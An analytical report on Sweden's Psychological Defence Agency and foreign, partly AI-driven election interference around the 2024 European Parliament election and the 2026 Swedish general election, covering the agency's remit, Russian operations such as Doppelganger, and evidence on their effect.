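# Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency and AI-driven election interference, 2024 to 2026

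## The agency and its role in protecting Swedish elections

The Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, MPF) is the Swedish government body that identifies and analyses foreign information manipulation aimed at Sweden and helps others counter it. It opened on 1 January 2022, before that September's general election. Sweden has since held two national votes, the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the general election of 13 September 2026. "Psychological defence" is an old term in Swedish defence planning for a society's ability to withstand propaganda and deception. It has little to do with psychology as a profession, and the agency's head of communications, Mikael Östlund, told Psykologtidningen, a magazine for psychologists, that none of its staff, then about 40, had trained in the subject.

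Sweden had similar bodies from the early Cold War until 2008, when the last of them closed. Magnus Hjort, the agency's Director General, was there when it closed and later wrote the 2020 inquiry report that preceded the new agency. Hjort's *Sveriges psykologiska försvar* (2024) describes how the older bodies spent peacetime planning, training and funding research to prepare for war. The present agency does much of its work in peacetime because foreign states now run influence campaigns then too, through the internet and social media.

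A 2021 government ordinance, *Förordning med instruktion för Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (Svensk författningssamling, the Swedish statute book), sets out the agency's tasks. Besides detecting and analysing influence attempts, the agency must train other public bodies, fund research, strengthen the population's resistance and report important findings to the government without delay. It may help media companies identify and respond to influence attempts, but only to the extent that they ask for it. The agency pays the journalism institute Fojo to train reporters. It also used to hold conferences for the media, which an outside organiser, Lindholmen Science Park, took over in 2025.

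The agency has offices in Karlstad and Solna and has grown every year. According to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026), it had 49 employees at the end of 2022, 57 in 2023, 77 in 2024 and 86 in 2025. Its costs rose from SEK 140 million in 2023 to 156 million in 2024 and 172 million in 2025. Most of the increase went to training, research and public information, where spending grew by half over the two years, to 78 million. Spending on operations, which means monitoring and analysing foreign activity, rose by only 7 per cent, to 95 million.

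### The campaigns of 2022 and 2023

In its first two years, the Psychological Defence Agency dealt with two large influence campaigns against Sweden. Christian Haag (2023), writing for the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts, identified them as one against the Swedish social services and the other about public burnings of the Quran.

Swedes call the first the LVU campaign, after the initials of the law on taking young people into care. It began as a protest movement inside Sweden. At the end of December 2021, days before the agency opened, several members gave interviews to Shoun Islamiyya, a YouTube channel run by the Egyptian blogger Mustafa al-Sharqawi, and the movement became global. According to Hjort, its central claim was that the social services systematically take Muslim children without legal grounds and give them to Christian homes, often to gay couples who sexually exploit them.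 The story had circulated since at least 2010 but had attracted little notice. By December 2022, a representative of the agency was calling the campaign the largest influence campaign ever to hit Sweden. The remark also appears in the agency's slides.

The second campaign exploited Quran burnings in Sweden. After one outside the Turkish embassy in January 2023, and others later that year, false claims spread that the Swedish state supported them. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State began to describe Sweden as a legitimate and priority target for terrorism. According to Hjort, Russia opportunistically amplified the picture of a country hostile to Islam. In August 2023, Iran broke into a text-message service and sent some 15,000 messages urging people in Sweden to take revenge on those who had burned the Quran. Hjort treats these events as an escalation of the LVU campaign, while the agency's annual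 report lists two separate campaigns. The difference matters little because many of the same groups pushed the same message.

Neither campaign was about an election, but both affected what the agency could do about elections. In 2023 operations took 63 per cent of its spending. No campaign of that size followed in 2024 or 2025, and the agency says this and its own growth helped it write more in-depth studies in 2025. Most of those studies were about interference in other countries' elections.

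### What counts as malign information influence

The agency's central term is malign information influence (otillbörlig informationspåverkan). Under the definition in its annual report, a foreign actor must be behind the activity and must intend to do harm or to influence Swedish perceptions, decisions or behaviour. The actor need not be a state, as the LVU campaign showed. Hjort considers the EU's term, foreign information manipulation and interference, equivalent.

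Taken literally, the second condition is very broad. It would cover an ambassador who writes an opinion piece for a Swedish newspaper to influence Swedish decisions, which nobody would call an attack. The word *otillbörlig*, "improper", has to exclude such cases. The agency's web page *The 2026 election* explains that the influence must be deliberately misleading, must aim to undermine open debate and must disrupt society. The government's *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*, the national strategy for psychological defence, includes intent to harm as a required part of the definition. Ministers adopted that strategy on 28 July 2026, according to *Svar på fråga 2025/26:1004* (2026), a written answer to parliament from the minister for civil defence.

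The agency's annual report and web page define malign information influence slightly differently. The difference matters for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts with false or misleading identities act together to manipulate debate, whether or not their posts are true. If a foreign operator used a hundred fake Swedish accounts to post only accurate crime statistics, this would meet the annual report's test, but it would meet the web page's criteria only if the false identities counted as the deception. The agency's analysts look at behaviour as well as content. They try to establish who the actor is, whether the accounts behave manipulatively or inauthentically, which messages they post and how far those messages spread.

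### Three cases

Foreign botnets are the clearest example of a threat within the agency's remit. A botnet here is a network of automated social media accounts under common control, rather than the network of hijacked computers the term refers to in cybersecurity. In its situational assessment ahead of the 2026 election, the agency described a recurring pattern in which one foreign actor uses some accounts to support a cause and others to attack it, in order to inflame the dispute. Analysts need evidence that the operator is foreign, but this is difficult to find because an automated account gives no reliable sign of where its owner is.

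A Swedish party could use generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video, to make a deepfake campaign video that shows an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Even if the video misled more voters than any botnet, it would fall outside the agency's remit because no foreign actor was involved. In its September 2025 response to the government inquiry *Ökad insyn i politiska processer* (2025), on transparency in politics, the agency said that it has no task to review or counter domestic influence. The use of AI makes no difference, because the remit depends on who is behind a video and why. If foreign accounts later copied the clip and pushed it at Swedish voters, their activity would fall within the remit, but the party's own publication would remain outside it.

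The agency's mandate does not cover a Swedish voter who starts a false rumour, such as that polling stations will close two hours early, even if the voter is lying on purpose. Correcting the rumour is a job for the Election Authority, which informs the public about when, where and how to vote. The agency can still play a limited role when such rumours spread. After the shooting at the Risbergska school in Örebro in 2025, when large amounts of misleading information spread online, its spokespeople went to the media and asked people not to pass on unconfirmed claims. They said they wanted to reduce the risk that foreign actors would exploit the situation, which they could do without judging any individual Swede's post.

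The agency limits its work to foreign actors more firmly than its founding ordinance does. The government's ordinance covers malign information influence "and other misleading information" directed at Sweden or Swedish interests, but does not contain the word "foreign". In *Our mission*, the agency repeats the ordinance's wording and adds "by antagonistic foreign powers".

### The free speech objection

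A state body that classifies information is awkward in a country whose constitution protects speech as strongly as Sweden's does. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences (Kungliga Krigsvetenskapsakademien) raised this concern in its response to the proposal for the agency, more as a warning about how to run such an agency than as a case against having one. It argued that psychological defence depends on public trust, which it can earn only if it fits smoothly into a system where little besides criminal law and official secrecy restricts information. The academy called this one of the most sensitive matters a state authority in a democracy has to handle.

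The agency replies mainly that its mission is to counter misleading information from abroad. In *Freedom of expression*, it leaves it to each person to decide which opinions to share. It applied this position to the hardest case it has faced, the burning of scriptures, maintaining that those who burned them had a right to do so and that foreign powers gain when Swedes begin to doubt such rights. In its response to the transparency inquiry, it backed a ban on foreign donations to parties but urged great caution over any proposal that might restrict the free formation of opinion. The agency's ordinance requires it to safeguard that freedom and gives it no power to delete posts, fine speakers or give orders to platforms.

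This answers the fear of censorship fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the question of who checks the agency's judgements. The agency addressed its 37 written operational reports of 2025 to the government and shared most of them with partner authorities, so outsiders have few chances to test its reasons for calling an account foreign or a claim misleading.

### Who does what at an election

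Foreign influence is only one risk to an election, and the agency has no authority over the voting itself. Sweden runs its elections through one national authority, 21 regional ones and 290 municipal ones. *Protecting Electoral Integrity*, Sebastian Bay's case study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, describes how the bodies around these authorities came to work together. The main tasks are divided as follows, according to Bay's study, the government's overview *Protecting the 2026 elections* and the Election Authority's page *Election security* (2026).

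| Body | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Election Authority (Valmyndigheten) | Plans and coordinates election protection; assesses risks to the voting process; informs voters |
| Security Service (Säkerhetspolisen) | Gathers intelligence and averts threats, including those from foreign states |
| Police Authority (Polismyndigheten) | Keeps public order; handles threats against elected representatives |
| County administrative boards (länsstyrelserna) | Register candidates, count votes and report incidents |
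| Civil Defence and Resilience Agency (Myndigheten för civilt försvar, MCF; formerly MSB) | Coordinates crisis preparedness; has helped municipalities to assess election risks |
| Psychological Defence Agency | Monitors foreign actors' information activity; shares its assessments; trains others |

These bodies meet in the national elections network, the permanent forum in which Swedish authorities coordinate the protection of elections. It grew out of a temporary group that the Election Authority asked for in 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 American presidential election. The Security Service and MSB chaired that group jointly through the 2018 election. An evaluation in early 2021 concluded that Sweden needed a permanent network, as the EU had recommended, and the Election Authority established one that October. The National Cybersecurity Centre, the Tax Agency and the Post and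 Telecom Authority joined in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Election Authority's *National elections network* (2026). The Post and Telecom Authority coordinates Swedish work under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms.

The network's members meet regularly, and more closely before and during an election year. They compare threat assessments, rehearse scenarios in tabletop exercises and can appoint working groups on matters such as cybersecurity or public communication. During the election period they run an operational forum so that an authority that spots a problem can quickly reach the one responsible for handling it. The network is also Sweden's point of contact for election cooperation within the EU. The Psychological Defence Agency has a separate European channel, the Rapid Alert System, through which member states and EU institutions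 share information on foreign manipulation.

No member of the network can give orders to the others. Swedish crisis management rests on the principle that whoever is responsible for a task in normal times stays responsible in a crisis. Bay notes that the Election Authority could advise and train local election bodies on security but could not command them. An amendment to the Elections Act that took effect on 1 December 2025 gave the Election Authority an explicit duty to support and coordinate election protection, and required county boards, municipalities and voting places abroad to report incidents to it promptly.

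On the same day, *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2021:936)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2025) came into force. It changed the Psychological Defence Agency's own instructions, adding participation in the joint protection of elections to the agency's listed tasks. The agency had by then belonged to the network for almost four years, and its monitoring before the European Parliament election of June 2024 had rested on its general mandate alone.

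## The European Parliament election of June 2024

Swedes voted in the European Parliament election on 9 June 2024, the last of its four days, to fill 21 of the 720 seats. Before the vote, the Psychological Defence Agency judged that Sweden was not a priority target for foreign election interference. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said at a press conference in late April, after the National Security Council had met with the party leaders or their stand-ins, that Sweden seemed to be a potential target but not a priority one, and that this could change quickly. On 5 June the minister for civil defence, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, told a Social Democratic member of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, that the electoral system was robust and that he saw no sign so far that Sweden was a particular target (Bohlin 2024, *Skydd mot påverkansoperationer i valet till Europaparlamentet* [Protection against influence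 operations in the European Parliament election]).

Neither politician explained the reasons in much detail. In *Så skyddar vi de demokratiska valen bättre* (How to protect democratic elections better), a brief for the Swedish think tank Frivärld, Patrik Oksanen quoted Kristersson's remark and offered four reasons of his own: Sweden has few seats, its large parties share a basic view of the Russian threat, its voting system is decentralised and its population is well educated.

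The small number of seats is probably the best of these reasons, since a campaign that moved one Swedish seat would have changed the make-up of the parliament by only about a seventh of one per cent. The agreement on Russia is also relevant, because Russia's main aim in this election was to weaken European support for Ukraine and no large Swedish party was arguing for that. Decentralisation makes it hard to tamper with the count, but it does not protect voters from being misled before polling day.

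Denmark, which has a similar profile, reached a similar view. In its threat assessment of 30 May, *Vurdering af truslen fra fremmede staters påvirkningsvirksomhed i forbindelse med Europa-Parlamentsvalget* (2024), the Danish military intelligence service FE thought it less likely that Russia would prioritise a prepared and coordinated campaign against the Danish vote.

### The agency's work before the vote

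According to Bohlin, the agency kept a special watch on the election throughout the spring. It also ran training and offered to meet with the parties in the Riksdag to discuss threats, risks and the parties' own vulnerabilities. He did not say how many parties accepted or whom the agency had trained.

Some of the work was public. On 24 May, Hjort sat on a panel at the European Commission's office in Stockholm. The Commission's announcement, *Fighting the invisible enemy* (2024), advertised recent examples of disinformation campaigns against Sweden and other member states, and advice on limiting their impact. Oksanen moderated the panel, which also included Swedish public radio's Russia correspondent, a policy manager from Google and a Commission communications expert.

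Bohlin's answer does not mention AI, and the agency does not seem to have issued any prominent warning about AI or deepfakes before this vote. Others did, including the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers. Before the election, EDMO's *Systemic Vulnerabilities, MIL, Disinformation Threats* (2024) rated AI-generated disinformation as a medium-high risk, one step below coordinated operations to amplify disinformation.

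Oksanen cited fake audio from Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a liberal party leader appeared to have rigged the vote and to want higher beer prices. He was more worried about fakes that merely exaggerate what people already believe. Viewers have little reason to doubt a video that makes an elderly president look somewhat frailer than he is, which also makes it hard to expose.

### The two EU channels

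Sweden exchanged information with other member states mainly through two bodies with different jobs. The Rapid Alert System deals with foreign information manipulation, and the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), coordinates the system. The agency and the Government Offices, the ministries' joint organisation, take part for Sweden. Member states share reports of incidents they have found and information about their own preparations, and they meet regularly before and during the election period.

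If German analysts find a copy of a well-known newspaper's website filled with invented articles, they can share the web addresses and the accounts that spread the links. The Swedish agency can then look for the same accounts, or the same method used in Swedish. The stories may look different, because operators tend to adapt a narrative to each country. Swedish authorities still decide how Sweden responds to anything it finds.

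The European Cooperation Network on Elections brings together national contact points, with support from the Commission. They discuss voter participation, cybersecurity, candidate safety and the running of elections, as well as foreign manipulation. In September 2023 they held a session on the threats and possible benefits of AI, such as translation for voters. The network also arranges exchanges of experts. In one exchange, in January 2023, the Swedish Election Authority hosted its Romanian counterpart in Stockholm to discuss election security, IT systems and postal voting from abroad.

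Some problems concern both channels. In Germany, false stories claimed that ballot papers with holes or cut corners were invalid, but the marks were there to help blind and visually impaired voters. Election officials need to correct such a claim whoever started it, while foreign-influence analysts need to know whether someone abroad is spreading it. The two groups met at the European Parliament in December 2023, and the elections network received regular updates from the Rapid Alert System. On 24 April 2024, the Belgian presidency of the EU Council activated the EU's crisis arrangements, but only for sharing information.

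After the election, the European Commission asked governments what they had done. Its *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) and the accompanying staff document list the answers by country. Sweden reported swift messaging against disinformation, support for independent media and fact-checkers, training for authorities, and use of the Rapid Alert System or related EU tools. Only seven member states reported all four. The answers are self-reported and do not show how much each measure achieved.

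### Attempts to interfere

The European Commission published its first findings in October 2024 for a meeting of the elections network. Its *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) recorded no major operation capable of disrupting the vote. However, the EEAS later counted 42 incidents linked to Russia around the election. They became more frequent in the last weeks before the vote, peaked between 6 and 9 June and continued well after the election.

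The best known of the Russian operations was Doppelganger, which had been running since 2022 and used fake websites that resembled those of established media. For this election, its operators imitated seven real news outlets and used 47 invented ones. Thousands of fake accounts on X and Facebook steered readers to more than 100 articles that mentioned the election. Researchers also found over 1,200 posts on X in June that matched the operation's pattern. Together these had more than 4 million views, or about 3,300 per post. The EU had nearly 360 million eligible voters, and nobody knows how many of the views came from people who could vote.

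In another operation, Overload, the operators sent fake material to 800 newsrooms and fact-checking organisations, hoping to waste their time. Fact-checkers wrote more than 250 articles debunking it. The European Commission counted this as a partial success for the operation, because each article took up working hours and gave the material extra publicity.

The Commission found Doppelganger activity aimed at the election in France and Germany and, to a lesser extent, in Poland, Italy and Spain. It named no incident in Sweden. This is consistent with the agency's assessment but gives it only limited support, because the Commission relied on reports from authorities, platforms and researchers, and larger countries attract more investigators. The Commission also noted that Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, had spread to 19 more EU countries in one week in March 2024, but it did not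 list them. Swedes could have come across Russian material even if no campaign targeted them.

In October 2024, Hjort told the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences that what was known by then confirmed the agency's judgement that Sweden was not a priority target. He was assessing his own agency's forecast, though the Commission's findings point to the same conclusion.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that most of the threats it found against the election were domestic. These were relatively small networks linked to people in local elections or campaigns, who mainly used fake accounts to make their side look more popular.

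### How much of it was AI

AI played a smaller part than the warnings had suggested. In the weeks before the vote, about 4 per cent of the disinformation that EDMO's fact-checkers examined contained AI-generated content, down from 5 per cent in the preceding months. The European Commission concluded that AI did not seem to have been used extensively and that, with few exceptions, highly manipulative deepfakes were not prominent. Cruder methods were more common, such as misleading captions on real pictures of politicians and obviously doctored videos.

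The 4 per cent figure needs care because it is a share of what fact-checkers chose to examine, and they can spot a fake video far more easily than a paragraph written by a chatbot. According to an FBI affidavit, Doppelganger's operators bought several accounts with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through five email addresses and used them to write and edit text alongside manual work. A figure based mostly on content that looks artificial would miss much of this text.

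Meta and OpenAI, whose services the operators used, found that AI had helped the operators little. Meta found "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" in Russian operations, and OpenAI found no meaningful increase in the operators' audience. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but Hjort gave the academy a similar account. He had seen AI used in many ways to produce text, pictures, sound and video quickly, but few advanced deepfakes that were truly believable. He expected this to change, and wanted the agency to get better at identifying such material and at using AI to analyse large amounts of data.

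Findings on deepfakes differ somewhat. The European Commission's 2025 report also cites election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, who found disinformation across the member states, including deepfake videos discrediting politicians. The two findings can both be true if such videos appeared in many countries but in small numbers. The Commission described one Russian-linked operation, CopyCop, that spread YouTube videos with AI-made faces and voices of French and EU leaders.

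The clearest use of AI in the campaign was domestic. Three research groups collected 131 examples of AI-generated material that five political parties in France, Belgium and Italy had published without labelling it. Pictures from one of them, Italy's Lega, ran as advertisements and reached an estimated 3 million users of Meta's platforms. That is close to the 4 million views of the Doppelganger posts on X, although users and views are different measures.

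Voters could also get wrong information without anyone trying to deceive them. The German newsroom Correctiv asked Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT about the election. None correctly identified the leading German candidates, and some answers referred users to Telegram channels that did not exist.

### The Social Design Agency files

In September 2024 a group of European media outlets published internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm with close ties to the state and one of the main organisations behind Doppelganger. The EU had sanctioned the firm in July 2023. Laine and Morozova (2024), reporting for Delfi Estonia and the investigative site VSquare, described a coordinated campaign that supported far-right parties in the European Parliament election and spread disinformation to undermine Ukraine.

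The leaked files show that the firm produced around 34 million comments and nearly 40,000 videos, memes and other graphic posts in the first months of 2024 alone. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Leaked Kremlin files reveal efforts to sway 2024 EU elections* names Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland among the main targets. These five countries have the most seats in the European Parliament, 367 of the 720. The list supports Oksanen's argument about seats, although the countries' importance to Ukraine could also explain the choice.

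The output figures come from the firm's own files, and a contractor has an incentive to exaggerate its work. The leak included a promotional video in which the head of the project, Ilya Gambashidze, wears a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops" while the screen advertises 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks. Even if the figures are accurate, comments that nobody reads do the firm's opponents no harm.

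Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), of Lund University's Psychological Defence Research Institute, examined more than 3,000 of the leaked documents to judge what the firm could really do. They found that the impact of Doppelganger had been overestimated. The Psychological Defence Agency published their study, *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, in May 2025. The university's summary of this finding is slightly more careful than the agency's, and attributes the mistake to "some Western analyses".

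Pamment and Tsurtsumia's other main finding, which is more awkward for bodies like the agency, is that countermeasures against the firm did not have the intended effect and that the firm exploited them to strengthen its position. The firm could, for example, show a client in Moscow an alarmed report from a Western government as evidence that the money is well spent. Exposing an operation can still be right, since voters and platforms need to know about it, but exaggerating its reach helps the operator.

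The Psychological Defence Agency has not fully taken this into account. Its *Information influence targeting European elections in 2025*, written after the Lund study came out, cites the numbers of comments and posts as proof of the campaign's "sheer scale", but does not mention that the agency's own published research had found the impact overestimated.

### Whether it changed any votes

The counts of posts, websites and comments are evidence of attempts to influence voters, but there is much less evidence that the attempts had an effect. Barbieri-Antonoglou (2025), in *The Role of Russian Disinformation in the 2024 European Parliament Elections*, pointed to the gains of far-right and Eurosceptic parties and suggested that Doppelganger may have contributed to them. Doppelganger was active in the same period as these gains, but the parties also had plenty of domestic issues to campaign on,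 and the suggestion is not based on any measurement of what voters saw or how they reacted. In Sweden, the distribution of seats barely changed from 2019. The Left Party and the Greens each gained one seat, and the Christian Democrats lost one.

Hjort reported that the overall view within the EU was that Russia had failed to influence the result. He was less sure about the slower effects of daily propaganda, which aims to shift opinion over years. He said nobody could yet tell how much of Europe's election results came from Russian influence on the debate and how much came from people in each country legitimately making up their minds.

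## Preparing for 2026: lessons from abroad, warnings about AI, and advice

In 2025 the Psychological Defence Agency studied other countries' elections to prepare for Sweden's own. It sent the government 12 thematic studies that year, most of them on interference in elections abroad, along with 11 regular summaries and 14 reports on particular events. According to its annual report, the agency wanted to learn how hostile actors behave before and during a vote, and what other states had done to protect themselves. It also published a short account of its observations, covering Moldova and Norway.

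Moldova elected a new parliament on 28 September 2025. The Psychological Defence Agency described a Russian effort that combined information influence with cyberattacks, vote buying and sabotage. Well-known Russian networks carried out much of the information influence, alongside large groups of pro-Russian websites and Telegram channels. Fake leaks were particularly common. Operators released deepfakes or forged documents and voice recordings on social media as if an insider had passed them on, to discredit parties and candidates and undermine confidence in the electoral process. Presenting a forgery as a leak makes it easier to believe, because nobody expects an official source to confirm a leak and poor sound seems natural in a secret recording.

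Norway voted the same month. Russia spread disinformation and amplified divisive messages there, partly to weaken support for Ukraine. Attackers also flooded websites with traffic to make them unreachable. The Norwegian Police Security Service linked an attack on the website of the Conservative Party, Høyre, to a pro-Russian hacker group. The Swedish agency reported the prevailing judgement that none of this had any impact, but did not explain the basis for it.

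The agency believes countries close to Russia have been especially exposed. But distance alone cannot explain the contrast between Norway and Moldova, since only Norway borders Russia. A likelier explanation is what Russia stood to gain. Moldovans were choosing between parties seeking closer ties with the EU and parties seeking closer ties with Moscow, while Norway's large parties broadly agree on Ukraine. Sweden is more like Norway in this respect, so although Moldova's election showed what Russia does when it cares a great deal about the result, Norway's was probably the better guide to what Swedes should expect.

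### How AI could be used against an election

The Psychological Defence Agency had given AI little prominence in public before the 2024 vote. That changed in February 2025, when it took part in the AI Action Summit in Paris and contributed to a report on AI and information manipulation from the OECD and VIGINUM, the French agency against foreign digital interference. The Swedish agency observed in *MPF at AI Action Summit Paris 2025* (2025) that innovation and competition now drive AI development more than security concerns do. It wrote a separate public warning for the Swedish election, *AI and election interference*, which covers several distinct dangers.

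Fabricated images, videos and voice recordings can harm a candidate directly or show an event that never took place. They can also support a written lie, because people find a fake headline more credible next to a realistic picture that seems to confirm it. The Psychological Defence Agency's *AI and malign information influence* adds that people may also suspect real material of being AI-made. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then dismiss it as fake.

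AI can also analyse large amounts of data and help a sender aim different messages at different groups. A foreign actor could tell rural voters that a party plans to raise fuel taxes and tell city voters that the same party plans to abolish them. Neither group would see the other's version. The agency worries that this gives people completely different pictures of reality and worsens polarisation.

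Fake news sites were already a Russian speciality in 2024, as Doppelganger had shown. Generative AI makes such sites much cheaper to build and fill, and fake people much cheaper to create. An operator can now set up large numbers of accounts with profile photos, believable life stories and a history of posts, and have them join discussions and form relationships. Together, the accounts can give the impression that many people hold an opinion. According to *When our thoughts lead us astray*, the Psychological Defence Agency's guide to common errors of judgement, this works because people more readily accept a claim, even a false one, if many others seem to believe it. Hundreds of accounts posting the same sentence is one of the easiest signs of a botnet to spot, and AI accounts can avoid it by varying their wording.

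In its situational assessment before the election, the agency noted that one user can now make a convincing fake that ordinary people spread widely on their own. A hostile actor may therefore not need a botnet. This complicates the work of the agency's analysts, who look partly for manipulative or inauthentic behaviour by accounts, because there is much less of it when thousands of real Swedes share a single video.

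The agency also warned that AI services can give wrong answers about candidates or the electoral process, as the German newsroom Correctiv had found in 2024. Unintentional chatbot errors do not meet the agency's own definition of malign information influence, and the Election Authority is responsible for telling voters the correct rules. The warning still made sense, because voters who turn up on the wrong day lose their vote whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

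The agency believes that foreign actors, especially Russia, are increasingly using AI-generated material against Europe. It did not quantify the increase, so its warning is more useful as a guide to methods than as an estimate of how often Swedes would encounter them.

### Cheap content and repetition

The warning also covers "AI slop", low-quality AI material that nobody designed to look authentic. Because it costs so little to make, the agency argued, hostile actors can produce more of it, and people will see it more often. Repeated exposure then makes the message feel familiar and therefore true, even if the material is not very credible. In its national strategy for psychological defence, the government similarly warns that AI helps hostile actors establish their narratives by repeating messages over time. The agency had covered the wider subject in October 2025 in *Janusansiktet* (The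 face of Janus), a report for the general public about the mental weaknesses that influence campaigns exploit and how AI can affect them.

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones, and researchers compare the ratings. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which they call a small effect. They found no sign that the effect weakened when the repeated statement kept only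 the gist of the original. This supports the agency's concern, because AI accounts can keep rewording the same message.

The effect was much weaker in some situations that resemble an election campaign. For headlines it was 0.17, with a margin of error extending almost to zero. When participants judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, the effect fell to 0.10 and may not have existed. Ye and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable.

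Repetition seems to affect pictures much as it affects text. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed participants genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to rate a mix of repeated and new ones. Participants found the repeated images more credible, whether genuine or AI-generated.

The agency's claim therefore holds reasonably well for plausible messages that people scroll past without thinking, but less well for absurd ones. A crude image can still have a plausible message. Even if nobody mistakes an AI picture of chaos at a polling station for a real photograph, it may still make the idea of a chaotic election more familiar. These experiments measured how true or credible people found something, not whether it changed their vote.

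### A capable opponent with other priorities

In spring 2026, the Psychological Defence Agency judged that Swedish elections were not then a priority target for Russian information influence. Its main reason was that Russia mostly wants to reduce support for Ukraine, and had less to gain from interfering in Sweden because Swedish parties and voters broadly agree on that support. The agency also reported far less influence activity against Sweden over the previous year than in 2022 and 2023.

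This assessment is compatible with the warning about AI, because it concerns what Russia wanted to do at the time, while the warning concerns what hostile actors are able to do. But if an operation once required months of preparation and fluent Swedish writers, a country that Russia was ignoring could expect some notice before Russia targeted it, and AI shortens that notice. The agency added that the situation could change rapidly and that Russia might look for new angles and adapt its messages to specific groups.

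The assessment of priorities also covered only Russia. According to the agency's annual report, China and Iran use information influence systematically too. On 31 August 2026, two weeks before the vote, the Psychological Defence Agency's *Nätverket Holiday* (2026) described a partly AI-driven botnet that the agency believed a state actor had bought and used against Sweden and several other countries.

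### Help for parties, journalists, public bodies and voters

On 21 November 2025, Hjort joined Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson at a press conference about the election. The slides, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *Ett tryggt och säkert val* (A safe and secure election, 2025), divide the agency's preparations into analysis, training and public communication. According to the slides, Swedish resilience is generally good, but any voter can be a target.

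The agency joined the Security Service and the National Cybersecurity Centre in offering all parties in the Riksdag support on how to recognise and handle foreign influence, much as in 2024. Parties outside the Riksdag were not included. Sweden elects its regional and municipal councils on the same day as the Riksdag, so thousands of local candidates depended on their parties to pass the advice on. The Swedish Government also planned a meeting at which the agency, the Security Service and the Election Authority would brief the party leaders. The agency does not appear to have published any briefing or guide specifically for parties or candidates in 2026. Some of the advice may have been too sensitive to publish, but that would hardly apply to a basic guide for candidates on dealing with deepfakes of themselves.

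Journalists had more training and guidance to choose from. In 2025 the Fojo institute ran four introductory courses and one advanced course for the agency. Agency staff lectured to media companies and journalism students, and the agency paid for scenario-based training with Folk och Försvar, an organisation for public debate on defence. The agency also has a handbook for reporters, *Countering information influence activities* (2023). Courses on foreign propaganda do little about a related problem, which is that people censor themselves to avoid threats. *Motståndskraft* (Resilience, 2026), from the Medier & demokrati programme at Lindholmen Science Park, reports that about 70 per cent of Swedes say they have changed how they express themselves online for this reason.

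Public bodies received the most practical help. In March 2025 the agency opened its capability portal (förmågeportalen), a website with methods and exercises that organisations can use to train themselves. Its three parts cover preventing influence attempts, handling them, and developing skills through exercises and evaluation. The agency also distributed nearly a thousand copies of *Påverkanskampanjen* (The Influence Campaign), a card game that teaches players how such a campaign is put together. After six regional exercises in 2025, staff in half of Sweden's counties had practised with their municipalities and local organisations. Before the election, the agency and the Election Authority organised training for municipalities and county administrative boards.

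The agency's election web page advised voters to be wary of material that stirs strong emotions, think before sharing it, check the source and look for verified information. The agency's AI warning also recommended reverse image searches, which show where else a picture has appeared online. The agency and the Post and Telecom Authority talked regularly with the major platforms about how to promote accurate election information and limit false content.

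### What is known about the effect

The agency estimates that its training and outreach reached about 18,000 people in 2025. About 12,500 of them attended lectures or panel discussions, while 435 took part in courses or exercises. The portal had about 5,500 visitors and 7,400 page views, so at least roughly two-thirds of visitors looked at only one page. The agency held four national courses, down from 14 the year before, though it ran more refresher sessions. It was reviewing its training and wanted the portal to free up staff.

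There is little evidence of what participants learned. Robert Grankvist, the agency's exercise coordinator, says evaluations and conversations show that participants find the activities relevant and of high quality. The agency rated its own results as good, which it can do when they at least match the previous year's, and concluded that its work had increased awareness and resilience. It has not reported any test of whether trained staff recognise or handle influence attempts better than untrained staff. The closest practical evidence is that the agency helped Swedish organisations respond to misleading information on about 20 occasions in 2025, sometimes after they spotted a problem themselves and asked for help.

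Research on repetition provides some indirect evidence about the advice to voters. Ye and colleagues found that a general warning that some statements might be false made no significant difference. Asking people to judge each statement helped, though the benefit seems to fade after about two days. Telling participants afterwards which statements had been false helped more, but only seven results support that finding. This suggests that "check before you share" is better advice than "be careful", and that correcting a specific rumour is worthwhile.

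Much of this research comes from other countries. In *AI-genererat innehåll och desinformation på sociala medier* (2026), the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) reviewed studies of AI-generated content and disinformation and called for more work on Nordic media, young people's vulnerability and how well detection performs in real conditions.

### Work with the EU after 2024

European cooperation became more important as the United States pulled back. In his foreword to the annual report, Hjort noted that the US government had closed units working against information influence, criticised the EU's work on disinformation and announced that it would leave the European centre in Helsinki for countering hybrid threats.

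The agency contributed to the European Democracy Shield, a plan that the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service presented in autumn 2025. The plan's main new body is a centre for democratic resilience inside the Commission, which is meant to give member states a shared picture of foreign influence and help them act together. This goes further than the Rapid Alert System. The agency also provided expert support to the EU's AI Board, which works on applying the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

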